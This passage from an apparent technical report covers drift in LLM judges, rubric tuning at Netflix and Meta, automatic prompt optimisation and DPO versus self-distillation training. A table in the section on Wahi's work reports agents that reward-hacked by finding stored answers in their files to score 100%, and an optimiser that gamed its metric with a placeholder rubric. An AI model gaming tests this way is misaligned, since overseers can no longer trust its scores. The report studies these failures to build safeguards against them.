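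Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge changed average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on chat replies and 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 items. It detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs when it had just 50 fixed items and re-scored them a quarter as often. Li also gave the judge a stricter prompt, which made the assistant appear to get worse. The method correctly attributed this apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chat replies and all 120 on summaries.

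The 200 items never change, so a team needs fresh human labels to detect the kind of drift that Kleinkop and colleagues define.

### When people change their standard

*AI Evals* notes that people's idea of a good answer changes as they read outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this *criteria drift*. In its study, nine experienced developers graded the output of a prompt that extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that only most entries had to be proper nouns. One of these two also twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A judge that learns from such labels learns a standard the person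 has already abandoned, even though the labels look reliable.

Criteria written after seeing outputs aren't always better than earlier ones. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people who had seen outputs added criteria about formatting and readability, but some of their earlier themes became less common, possibly because the examples had narrowed their attention. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) notes that several evaluation tools still require all the criteria in advance, so a team using one has to plan for revisions itself. If reviewers keep overruling the judge on the same kind of case, it makes sense to examine the written criteria and leave the judge unchanged, as *RubricCraft* (2026) does.

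People are also inconsistent when they rate the same thing twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings repeat perfectly, was 0.59. One person's rating had to move by more than 4.4 points out of ten to clearly show a change of opinion.

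Between the two rounds, the team fitted an LLM evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose a new set of AI-written ideas. The new set scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44 points, so the improvement disappeared once the team corrected for the shift. The 0.44-point rise could itself be chance (p = 0.12), and almost half of the AI-written ideas appeared in both rounds, so the study doesn't show that the fitting was useless. The result is still a good reason to mix some old conversations into every labelling round, because otherwise a team can't distinguish better replies from more generous reviewers. Judgments of whether a refund followed the policy should be more repeatable than judgments of research ideas, but judgments of tone may not be.

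A related shortcut is to convert the judge's scores into expected human scores with a fixed correction. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), this works only for measures on which the choice of annotator makes little difference.

### Netflix's weekly check on its judges

The most complete account of how a company guards against judge drift comes from Netflix, and covers recommendation explanations rather than assistant chats. Each explanation is a short message that links a suggested title to something the member has watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes three judges, one for each condition every explanation must meet. Netflix keeps the conditions confidential.

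The benchmark started with about 900 explanations. Writing experts composed some to cover known faults, a language model generated borderline ones, and the rest came from the explanation system. People labelled them and wrote a reason for every failure. About 54% were failures, far more than in real output, because a realistic mix would have included too few failures to learn from.

To tune a judge, the team changes only its *rubric*, the written standard inside the prompt:

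1. The judge labels the examples and gives its reasons.
2. The software collects the wrong labels. It also collects failures that the judge rejected for a different reason from the human's, which another model identifies.
3. A further model rewrites the rubric in response to these errors.
4. The loop repeats, and the team keeps the rubric with the best score on a validation set.

The score is three times the recall (the share of bad explanations the judge rejects), plus the specificity (the share of good ones it accepts), plus the share of bad explanations it rejects for the right reason. (Kong and colleagues swap the names of recall and specificity because they count a pass as the positive result.) A judge with 90% recall, 80% specificity and the right reason for 70% of bad explanations scores 4.2, while one with 80% recall, 95% specificity and the same 70% scores 4.05. Netflix chose these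 weights because members see the bad explanations that the judge accepts, whereas the system can rewrite a good one that it wrongly rejects.

Kong and colleagues compared this method with tuning on wrong labels alone, across eight random splits of the data. On the two conditions where the starting rubric left room for improvement, including the reasons improved recall more than using labels alone. On one of them, it also made the judge reject more good explanations. On the other, tuning without reasons produced only worse rubrics, so the procedure kept the original. They report changes from the starting rubric rather than the judges' absolute accuracy.

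The reasons matter because Netflix uses each judge to give feedback as well as to filter. When a judge rejects an explanation, the system sends the judge's reason to the generating model, which gets up to three more attempts. More than 75% of explanations passed within that limit, and Netflix drops any that still fail. A customer-service operator can't drop a failed answer, because the customer is waiting, so it would have to hand off the conversation.

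Every week during the test, people rated a fresh sample of about 300 explanations. It included some that had passed at once, some that had passed after revision and some that the system had dropped. New titles got extra weight because changes in the catalogue would show up there first. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict became the reference. The team then scored the judge J and each human rater in the group H against that reference, and required

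$$
M(J) \ge \text{mean}(M(H)) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(H))
$$

for each measure M, such as recall. If three raters have recalls of 92%, 88% and 84%, their mean is 88% and their standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge must reach 80%. In a harder week with recalls of 90%, 78% and 66%, the mean is 78%, the standard deviation is 12 points and the judge needs only 54%.

A band that widens with human disagreement avoids penalizing the judge on cases that people also find hard. But it lets careless raters lower the standard, and in the second week the judge could miss almost half of the bad explanations without triggering an alert. A fixed minimum for recall would prevent this. A smaller bias works against the judge, because the majority verdict includes each rater's vote but not the judge's.

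An alert starts another round of tuning. A person must approve the new rubric before Netflix deploys it, and the team keeps the old one in case it needs to revert. The five-week online test triggered no alerts because the judges stayed within the band every week, including on new titles. That stability is encouraging, but the repair procedure remains untested on live drift. The small gains in viewing during the test don't show whether the procedure works either, because the comparison group saw no explanations.

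Kong and colleagues also treat a lasting fall in the pass rate of first drafts as a sign that the generating model has got worse. Li's experiments show that this needs checking, because a judge that had become stricter would produce the same fall.

The people who read the samples found problems that the agreement figures might never reveal. Some explanations met every condition but still sounded odd. Others compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural settings. Because the raters and the judges follow the same guidelines, they can both miss such a problem and still agree perfectly. When a problem recurs, Netflix's experts rewrite the guidelines, which updates the raters' instructions and the judges' rubrics together.

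### A judge that went unaudited for a year

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a panel of judges at Meta that had helped people review businesses' chat agents for more than a year before anyone compared it with independently audited labels on live traffic. For failures that were the agent's own fault, the panel's recall plus specificity minus 1 was −0.022, no better than chance. Tests of the separate components had looked acceptable, and the people working with the judges had made up for the errors. Because there was no earlier audit, nobody can tell whether the panel had drifted or had never worked.

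By the final audit, the figure had risen to 0.55, close to the 0.61 of the human comparison. In Meta's process, the first reviewer labels a conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, and a stronger reviewer settles any disagreement. The team then decides whether to correct the label, rewrite the guideline or change the judge. It did all three during the same period, so the audits can't show which helped most. In a longer record of one agent, ten more weeks brought almost no further gain, and one of the judge's scores fell by 0.07.

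### PromptOps and the timing of repairs

Kleinkop and colleagues deliberately caused drift to study how to correct it. They used German and English online-shopping conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each test covered 500 turns and abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The study measured error as the average distance between the judges' scores and the human scores.

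The team compared five ways of revising a judge's prompt. GEPA uses a model to analyze the judge's errors and rewrite the instructions. SIMBA adds rules or worked examples from earlier cases. Rubric Synthesis uses a stronger model to write twelve new rubrics and tests them against the current one. Simulated annealing and a tree-structured Parzen estimator both search for the best set of past cases to include in the prompt as examples.

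Before the drift tests, the team screened 23 versions and combinations on streams without a shift. Using more tokens did not always reduce error. With the Gemma judge, a medium version of SIMBA used 18.7 million tokens and reached an error of about 0.5, while a larger version used 26.3 million and did no better. Only the small and medium versions of Rubric Synthesis were among the efficient choices for both judges.

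The team kept six configurations per judge for the drift tests. This table shows how much four of them reduced the error, compared with a prompt that nobody revised, on one of the three types of stream:

| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after it | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, medium Rubric Synthesis | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT, GEPA then example search | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
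| Gemma, large Rubric Synthesis | 59% | −11% | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma, medium SIMBA | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |

Rubric Synthesis did well before the shift but then fell behind the unrevised prompt. It did even worse on another type of stream, where its medium version's first revision after the shift gave the GPT judge more than twice the error of the unrevised prompt. The choice of test cases probably contributed. Prompts were revised after turns 163 and 265, and the default setting tested each new prompt on the previous revision's training cases. At turn 265, those cases came from turns 96 to 163, all before the shift. By the last part of the stream, every configuration in the drift tests was again ahead of the unrevised prompt, though most had not regained their earlier advantage.

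These revisions followed a fixed schedule. In a smaller experiment with the GPT judge, the team instead started a revision whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached a limit of 0.4 or 0.6. The quickest setting, 20 turns and a limit of 0.4, had the lowest errors, 0.49 with GEPA and 0.47 with Rubric Synthesis, compared with 0.59 and 0.53 on the fixed schedule. Another table in the paper lists the scheduled GEPA result as 0.55. With Rubric Synthesis, the slowest setting did worse than the schedule. Quicker settings also led to more revisions, but Kleinkop and colleagues don't report how many tokens each timing used.

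The judge in these tests received a human score immediately after every turn, but an operator that labels one conversation in a hundred would need 2,000 conversations to collect 20 labels. The tests used one benchmark and three runs per condition, so the results support acting quickly on good labels but not choosing any particular optimiser.

### What an optimiser can do to a judge

Automatic revision has a further weakness, because the optimiser keeps whatever raises the score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of running such loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. The paper counts eleven kinds of failure, although its list has twelve entries, and groups them into four classes:

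| Class | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | A judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that leaked memory | An expert gave it 1 |
| Faulty measures or software | An optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and the software turned the unreadable answers into 3s | The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the empty rubric |
| Wrong reference labels | An import error marked an agreement without required tax clauses as compliant | The optimiser deleted the correct tax rules |
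| Reward hacking | Agents found stored answers in their files | They scored 100%, against 68.1% without access |

Wahi also tried, over six rounds, to bring a code-quality judge's scores closer to reference scores for 54 software directories. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
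| 2 | Tighter definitions against leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for subscriptions left open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording the rubric stops helping, but that fixing the output order does help, because a model that writes the score first will then justify it. This is plausible, but the last round matched only three more reference scores than the first, and Wahi ran each round once. People wrote the reference scores for 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on those scores produced the rest. Netflix's rubric changes did improve its judges, so any limit on how much such changes can help depends on the task.

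Other evidence suggests that judges do not always follow a new rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the replies unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did in the Gemma part of the test and 32.2% in the Llama part. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty. A team that edits a refund rule should test the judge on conversations for which the old and new rules give opposite verdicts.

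Wahi's remedy is to let code overrule the models. One model diagnoses the failures, another drafts a change to the prompt and a third reviews it, but none of them can apply it. Code rejects a draft before the review if it:

- makes too many edits or adds too many examples at once
- tells the assistant to read files or run commands
- breaks the prompt or changes the required output format

The software then applies an approved change, reruns the cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls. The models never see the held-out cases. The tests also include one case that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

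Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals over roughly 50 revisions. Six were changes that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six are the best evidence for the design. The total of 13 is slightly too high because it includes the placeholder rubric, which another part of the paper says a person caught.

### Overfitting a judge to its calibration set

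Each time a team uses the same labelled cases to choose a prompt, the score on those cases becomes less trustworthy. This is partly because a prompt can score well by luck. If 20 prompts each had a true agreement of 70% with people and made their errors independently, the chance that at least one matched 13 or more of 15 labels would be about 93%. The team would pick that prompt and report agreement of 87% or higher. Real revisions share many errors, which weakens the effect. But revisions also add rules aimed at particular mistakes, and those rules may be wrong for other conversations.

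Wahi's judge matched human labels on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but with the same prompt it matched the labels on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set included those 15 and the judge repeated its verdicts on them, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of that gap may come from the labels, because a model wrote them for the other 39.

The usual protection is a separate set of labelled cases that nobody uses to revise the prompt. The team should check it rarely, because repeatedly choosing prompts by their score on it turns it into another tuning set. The set also has to be large enough, since many of Wahi's held-out sets had four to eight cases, and a single case could move the score by 12 to 25 points. It needs new cases too, because, as the PromptOps revisions suggest, old ones can favour a prompt that no longer suits the traffic. Netflix adds its weekly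 labels to the training and validation data. A chat operator could do the same with half of each week's labels and reserve the other half for testing.

### Which checks belong in code

The developers in the study by Shankar and colleagues preferred code for formats, counts and exact phrases, and a model for vaguer criteria. They also found code easier to trust because they could read and edit it. In customer service, a similar division might look like this:

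| Question | Check with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the refund within the limit? | Code | It only compares two numbers |
| Does the tool call have a valid format? | Code | The format is exact |
| Does a claimed refund appear in the log? | A judge for the claim, code for the log | The wording varies but the log doesn't |
| Did the assistant ask for something it already knew? | Judge | The customer may have said it in many ways |
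| Does the reply answer the question? | Judge | Many different answers are acceptable |
| Is the tone suitable? | Judge, with human samples | People have to set the standard |

Code and judges also work well together. Luo and Gao have small judges answer separate yes-or-no questions, then combine the answers with fixed logic. For instance, the software attributes a failure to the agent alone if a judge finds an agent error and no judge finds missing business information. The team can therefore change the definition of a failure without changing how any judge evaluates a conversation.

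Code checks have serious weaknesses of their own, most obviously in handling rewording. One of Wahi's checks divided the number of words shared by an answer and a reference passage by the number of distinct words across the two, and required at least 0.5. An answer that quotes only the 12 important words of a 30-word passage scores 0.4 and fails, even if an expert would accept it. The scan for forbidden instructions has the opposite problem, since it misses any phrasing its author didn't foresee.

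Code can also implement the wrong reading of a rule. Two of the developers wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that "#Nike" should not count as a name, while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, a search for the "#" character, which suited only one of them. More grading couldn't fix this, because every version of the check that the tool generated implemented the same wrong reading.

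Rules also accumulate as policies change. If their errors were independent, sixty checks that each wrongly flag 0.5% of good replies would together flag about 26% of them. Old rules may also contradict new ones. In Wahi's system, the instructions let the drafting model add three examples, but the code rejected more than one, and this mismatch caused some of the 13 rejections.

Each rule check needs an owner, a link to the policy it enforces and a few example conversations that it should pass or flag. Where possible, it should read values such as the refund limit from the current policy instead of storing a copy. Checks that can block a reply need especially few false alarms, while the others can send a conversation for review. If a check hasn't flagged anything for months, the team should run it on a known failure, because the assistant may have stopped making the mistake or the check may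 have stopped working.

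## Training experiments: what preference pairs do to a model

Even when a team trusts its labels, the wrong training method can ruin a working model. Jiang and colleagues saw this when they trained V4 of CARE-31B in three ways on the same 280 repaired decisions, with the same training budget each time.

| Method | Goal of the training | Simulated cases passed (%) | Bad-case rate (%) | Release score |
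|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (V4 as it was) | – | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 |
| SFT | Imitate the repaired reply | Not tested | Not tested | – |
| DPO | Prefer the repaired reply to the original | 15.1 | 1.88 | 56.61 |
| Self-distillation | Match a copy of the model that has the diagnosis and the repair | 94.1 | 1.97 | 96.07 |

The model trained with SFT called tools without stopping. The team saw this in a quick check on one case and didn't run the full test. The DPO run finished normally, but its model handed customers to a human agent in its first turn. Only self-distillation produced a version that Keeta could deploy, which became V5.

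### How self-distillation works

SFT and DPO both train on fixed texts, including phrasing from GPT-5.6 Sol that CARE-31B would rarely use. In *self-distillation*, the model being trained (the student) writes a new reply to the original request, and training adjusts the student's token probabilities at each point in that reply.

A frozen copy of V4 acts as the teacher. Its input contains the same request plus the diagnosis, the policy in force at the time and the repair. The teacher doesn't write a reply. At each position in the student's reply, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the next token. The loss at that position is

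$$
\ell = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{v} q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\Big)
$$

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens.

Suppose the student has written "I've" in the blender conversation and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "issued" and 0.1 to "checked" as the next token. The teacher, which has the repair in its input, assigns them 0.05 and 0.7 respectively. These two tokens add about 1.24 to the loss (0.7 × log 7 + 0.05 × log(1/12)), and training moves the student towards "checked". Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the student's and teacher's probabilities nearly match, so the loss is close to 0.

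Jiang and colleagues believe this is why the method stayed stable. A model trained on fixed texts has to fit every word, and a few hundred such texts do nothing to keep its behaviour from changing elsewhere. SFT worked in their first version, V0, with about fifty times as much data, which supports the part of the explanation about data size. The method also seems to tolerate different settings, since four variants of the self-distillation loss passed between 90.9% and 94.1% of the cases.

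The comparison covers only one base model, one set of repairs and one reported run each of SFT and DPO. The team updated all of the model's weights and trained on the repairs without mixing in older conversations. They also don't report the β or the learning rate (the size of each training step) for the DPO run, and gentler settings might have prevented the failure. The experiment therefore shows only that DPO can fail badly on a small batch.

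The information given to the teacher matters too. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* that a reference solution may explain the right answer without addressing the student's own mistake. Applying the same hint to the whole attempt also interferes with steps that were already correct. Their method repairs the student's own reasoning and applies the diagnosis only to the faulty part, which improved results on several datasets. CARE avoids much of this problem by cutting each conversation at the first wrong decision.

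### Why the bad-case rate looked good

Jiang and colleagues attribute the DPO model's low bad-case rate to how few decisions it made. That can't be the whole explanation, because the inspection is also supposed to check whether the assistant covered the available solutions and whether a handoff was appropriate. The DPO model failed about 85% of the simulated cases. If needless handoffs caused most of those failures, the inspection should have flagged them, but it confirmed a defect in fewer than 2% of conversations. Perhaps the external model accepts any handoff that no rule forbids.

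This blind spot could also make a much better model look better than it is. A version that needlessly handed over an extra 3% of customers would score no worse on this measure, and might score better. An operator should therefore report the handoff rate beside the bad-case rate.

### How the better reply can become less likely

The DPO loss allows this kind of failure because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With β at 0.1, these two outcomes have the same loss:

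| Log-ratio of chosen reply | Log-ratio of rejected reply | Chosen reply, compared with before training | Rejected reply, compared with before training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 7.4 times as likely | 0.05 times as likely | 0.474 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.37 times as likely | 0.0025 times as likely | 0.474 |

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so in the second row the lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair. In the blender conversation, it might go to "Let me transfer you to a colleague." This would fit the collapse at Keeta, but Jiang and colleagues don't report the probabilities needed to confirm it.

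*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect *likelihood displacement*. The preferred replies become less likely even as the loss keeps falling. The effect can be severe even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token replies. It can also be harmless, because the probability may move to other good replies. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihood of both chosen and rejected replies dropped sharply after DPO, on both training and test examples.

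One important cause of displacement is similarity between the two replies. If they share most of their words, training that makes the rejected reply less likely tends to make the chosen one less likely too. CARE's repairs make the smallest change that corrects a decision, which makes it clear what was wrong but also tends to produce pairs in which displacement is most likely.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that one training step raises a reply's probability if the reply wins comparisons more often than the current model predicts. If the true chance of winning is 80%, the reply becomes more likely when the model predicts 60% and less likely when it predicts 90%. According to the same theorem, the probability of a reply that appears in no pair doesn't change. In a real network, all replies depend on the same weights, so training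 can also shift the probabilities of replies that aren't in the data.

Several remedies change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's measure of how far the model has moved from its reference. A simpler option is to add the SFT loss on the chosen reply. This would break the tie between the two rows above, because the SFT loss is 3 higher in the second. But SFT also failed on Keeta's repairs, so adding it might not have rescued the run. With any of these losses, a team can track the probability of chosen replies on held-out pairs and stop to investigate if it falls steadily.

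### Which replies to put in a pair

To find out which half of a pair matters more, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, collected five replies to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. These are its scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies, after training on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset:

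| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen reply from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected reply from high to worst added only 2.9. In a tighter comparison with identical chosen replies, using worse rejected replies added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

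Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They argue that once the chosen replies are not much worse than the model's own, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected replies matters most. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs written entirely by weaker models. DPO raised its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 64.5, but SFT on the same chosen replies lowered it to 56.1.

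The two results conflict less than they seem to. Both teams ran their main experiments on the same starting model, but Pan and colleagues found their largest differences in chat quality. Their model's score on a set of school maths problems changed little, from 79.3 with low-quality chosen replies to 80.4 with the best. Geng and colleagues' main results are averages over eleven benchmarks that include maths and general knowledge, where the wording of a reply matters less.

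A wrong answer in the chosen reply may not hurt on some tasks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of maths solutions, testing every combination of right and wrong final answers. All four combinations improved on the base model's accuracy of about 71.1%, reaching between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one in which the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected answer was right. The model probably learned more from the solutions' reasoning than from their final answers.

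I would not assume this holds for refund questions. A strong model has already learned school maths, but someone has to supply a company's refund window, and a pair of wrong answers doesn't include it. An operator with a limited budget should spend it on making sure the chosen replies are correct before looking for worse rejected ones.

Lee and colleagues also found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality matched or beat training on all 16,500, and that even 1,000 selected pairs helped.

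It is useful to include a small share of replies from the model being trained. When Pan and colleagues drew 10% of their data from the current model, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen replies were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain, and the score on a truthfulness test fell by about two points when the chosen replies were good.

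A loop that runs on live traffic collects such replies without extra work, because the rejected reply in each pair is one of the assistant's own failures. But if the rejected replies always come from the current model and the chosen ones stay fixed, DPO does almost the same thing as SFT. On UltraFeedback, Pan and colleagues measured scores of 37.6 for this kind of DPO and 35.8 for SFT on the chosen replies.

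### When the chosen replies share a habit

DPO can also exaggerate a difference that nobody meant to teach. Geng and colleagues built pairs that differed in the number of bold section headings, then counted the headings that Llama 3.2 3B produced after training:

| Training | Average headings per reply |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on replies with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
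| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both replies | 6.1 |

The chosen replies in the third row had only three headings each, yet the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. SFT teaches a model to copy the amount of a feature in the examples, while DPO pushes it toward more or less of that feature, and the pairs set no limit on the change.

Training could also exaggerate differences in length and tone. If support agents open every chosen reply with an apology and the rejected replies have none, the model may start apologising in every sentence. Meituan's rewriting model removes repetition, so its chosen replies are probably shorter on average, and too much training on them could make an assistant curt. The effect should be weaker than in an experiment built around one feature, because real pairs differ in many ways.

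To guard against the problem in the last row of the table, the team can compare the chosen and rejected replies on length, apologies, questions and handoffs before training, and add pairs in which the feature is equal or reversed. Handoffs need particular care. If the chosen reply is a handoff in 60 of 280 pairs and the rejected reply is one in only 10, the model can easily lower its loss by handing over more often. Jiang and colleagues don't report this balance for Keeta's repairs, but an imbalance could help explain the collapse.

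### How many wrong labels DPO tolerates

A few wrong labels do limited damage. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) randomly reversed some of the labels in 19,852 preference pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them. A reward model then compared its replies with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good.

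| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, which trains towards less certain labels | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, which corrects the loss for a known error rate | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two methods assess each pair separately. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, gives less weight to a label that the model in training strongly contradicts. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair's label as a mixture of correct, reversed and tied, in proportions that depend on how far the model agrees with it.

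Both methods beat ordinary DPO even with no labels reversed, so they do more than undo the planted errors. They are also poor at finding those errors. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the others. Luo and colleagues report that PLC-DPO's corrections changed reversed pairs no more often than chance, though Cho and colleagues report that in their own tests it separates reversed pairs from the others fairly well. Neither method's flags are reliable enough to use as a list of labels to correct.

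Pairs with no real winner are harmful too. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of their pairs with ties, PLC-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. An annotation form should therefore let annotators mark two replies as equally good, and the team can leave those pairs out of training.

Methods designed to tolerate wrong preference labels do not always help. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, compared several with ordinary DPO on summaries of online posts. With 20% of labels reversed, cDPO won 14% of its comparisons against ordinary DPO, lost about 36% and tied the rest. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports that its robust variants did slightly worse than the baselines when few labels were wrong and better when many were.

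Qu and colleagues' own method learns a weight for each pair. On summaries with 20% of labels reversed, correctly labeled pairs got an average weight of 0.72 and reversed pairs got 0.33. On dialogues with 40% reversed, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely differed between the two groups.

No method can reliably detect a wrong label when the two replies are closely matched. If 80% of people prefer reply A to reply B, an annotator who chooses B may be careless or may be one of the 20% who prefer it. Luo and colleagues show that if reversed and correct labels are equally common, even a method given the exact true preference would misclassify one label in five. A second annotator is more useful for such pairs than a more sophisticated loss function.

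These training runs also reversed labels at random, whereas a judge that favours long replies makes the same mistake repeatedly. Luo and colleagues simulated both kinds of error and measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one. Ordinary DPO was off by 0.38 radians on average with random errors and 0.59 with errors tied to an irrelevant feature. For errors of the second kind, the best correction method reduced the angle only to 0.57, while correct labels would have given about 0.15. A team that finds a consistent bias in its judge should therefore correct the labels before training.

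### Forgetting and old examples

Preference training can damage abilities that none of the pairs concern, and a team that measures only chat quality can miss the damage. After Pan and colleagues trained a model on low-quality chosen replies from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset, its chat score rose from 12.7 to 15.2, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.3 to 66.5. With the best chosen replies, the instruction-following score fell only to 72.3.

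The training method matters as well as the data. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on programming problems, then tested whether it could still follow instructions, chat and answer general questions. Self-distillation on the model's own attempts balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful answers from the same teacher learned the new task less well than self-distillation and forgot more. This supports Jiang and colleagues' explanation, because the two methods differed only in how the model learned from the teacher.

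Teams usually mix old examples with the new ones as a precaution. A team with 280 repairs, for instance, might add 2,800 earlier decisions that the assistant handled well. One example in eleven would then push the model to change, and the other ten would help keep the rest of its behaviour steady. Too many old examples would slow the correction. Examples from before a policy change need the old policy in their prompts, or they will teach the model to break the new one.

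The right proportion of old successes to repairs is uncertain, and Jiang and colleagues didn't try adding old successes to the SFT or DPO runs. A team can find a workable proportion by training three versions, one with no old successes, one with as many as there are repairs and one with ten times as many, then testing each on the new failures and on cases that the old model passed. Three training runs are practical when there are only a few hundred repairs.

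### Why preference training worked elsewhere

Several teams have reported success with DPO, so the collapse at Keeta needs an explanation.

| Team | Preference pairs | Model's task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeta (CARE) | 280 | Reply to customers and call tools | Whole simulated conversations | Immediate handoffs |
| Meituan (WOWService) | Not given | Reply to customers and call tools | Sample cases of eight known problems | All eight repair rates rose |
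| Wu and colleagues | 117 | Choose a help article or ask a question | 200 held-out conversations | Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 90.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,000 selected | Solve maths problems | Maths and science benchmarks | Gains of up to about 2 points in maths |

A shortage of data can't be the whole reason, because Wu and colleagues succeeded with fewer than half as many pairs. But their model had a much narrower task. It only picked an article or asked a question, so it had less room to drift than a model that writes replies and can end the conversation. Their pairs also favoured clarifying questions in some cases and not in others, so no single response was always the safe choice.

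The training differed too. Meituan's assistant also goes through a reinforcement learning stage that rewards correct solutions, which could repair some of the damage from DPO. The loss Meituan printed isn't the standard one, so the two teams may have used different objectives. Repeating Keeta's DPO run with a lower learning rate, and again with old decisions mixed in, would show whether the settings or the small batch caused the collapse.

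Meituan's test could also have missed much of such a collapse. An assistant that transfers every customer at once never repeats itself, invents a fact or offers a wrong solution, so it would do well on several of the eight problems. It would do badly at offering compensation and moving the process forward, but those rates also rose, which suggests that Meituan's model didn't fail in this way. Still, a team that tested only for repetition and false claims could have approved Keeta's DPO model, whose failure was obvious in a test that covered the whole conversation and the outcome of the order.

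## Evidence for the release decision: regression tests, online experiments and a withdrawn update

A revised model can pass one release test and fail another. Keeta's DPO model, for example, passed on its low bad-case rate but failed on its immediate handoffs. Teams therefore combine several tests.

| Test | Good at detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression set | Known failures that return | Failures nobody has written a case for |
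| Simulated conversations | Wrong actions over several turns | Problems that simulated customers don't raise |
| Expert trial use | Odd behaviour that no test covers | Rare failures |
| Comparison on live traffic | Changes in what users do and how they rate it | Harm that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Staged rollout with rollback | Rare failures, strain on the service | Harm that builds up over months |

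### What each test can detect

The value of a regression set depends on its cases. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), models repaired programs after a change in the software those programs relied on, and automatic tests determined which repairs were released. Tests with typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that exercised the documented change reduced this to 6.5%.

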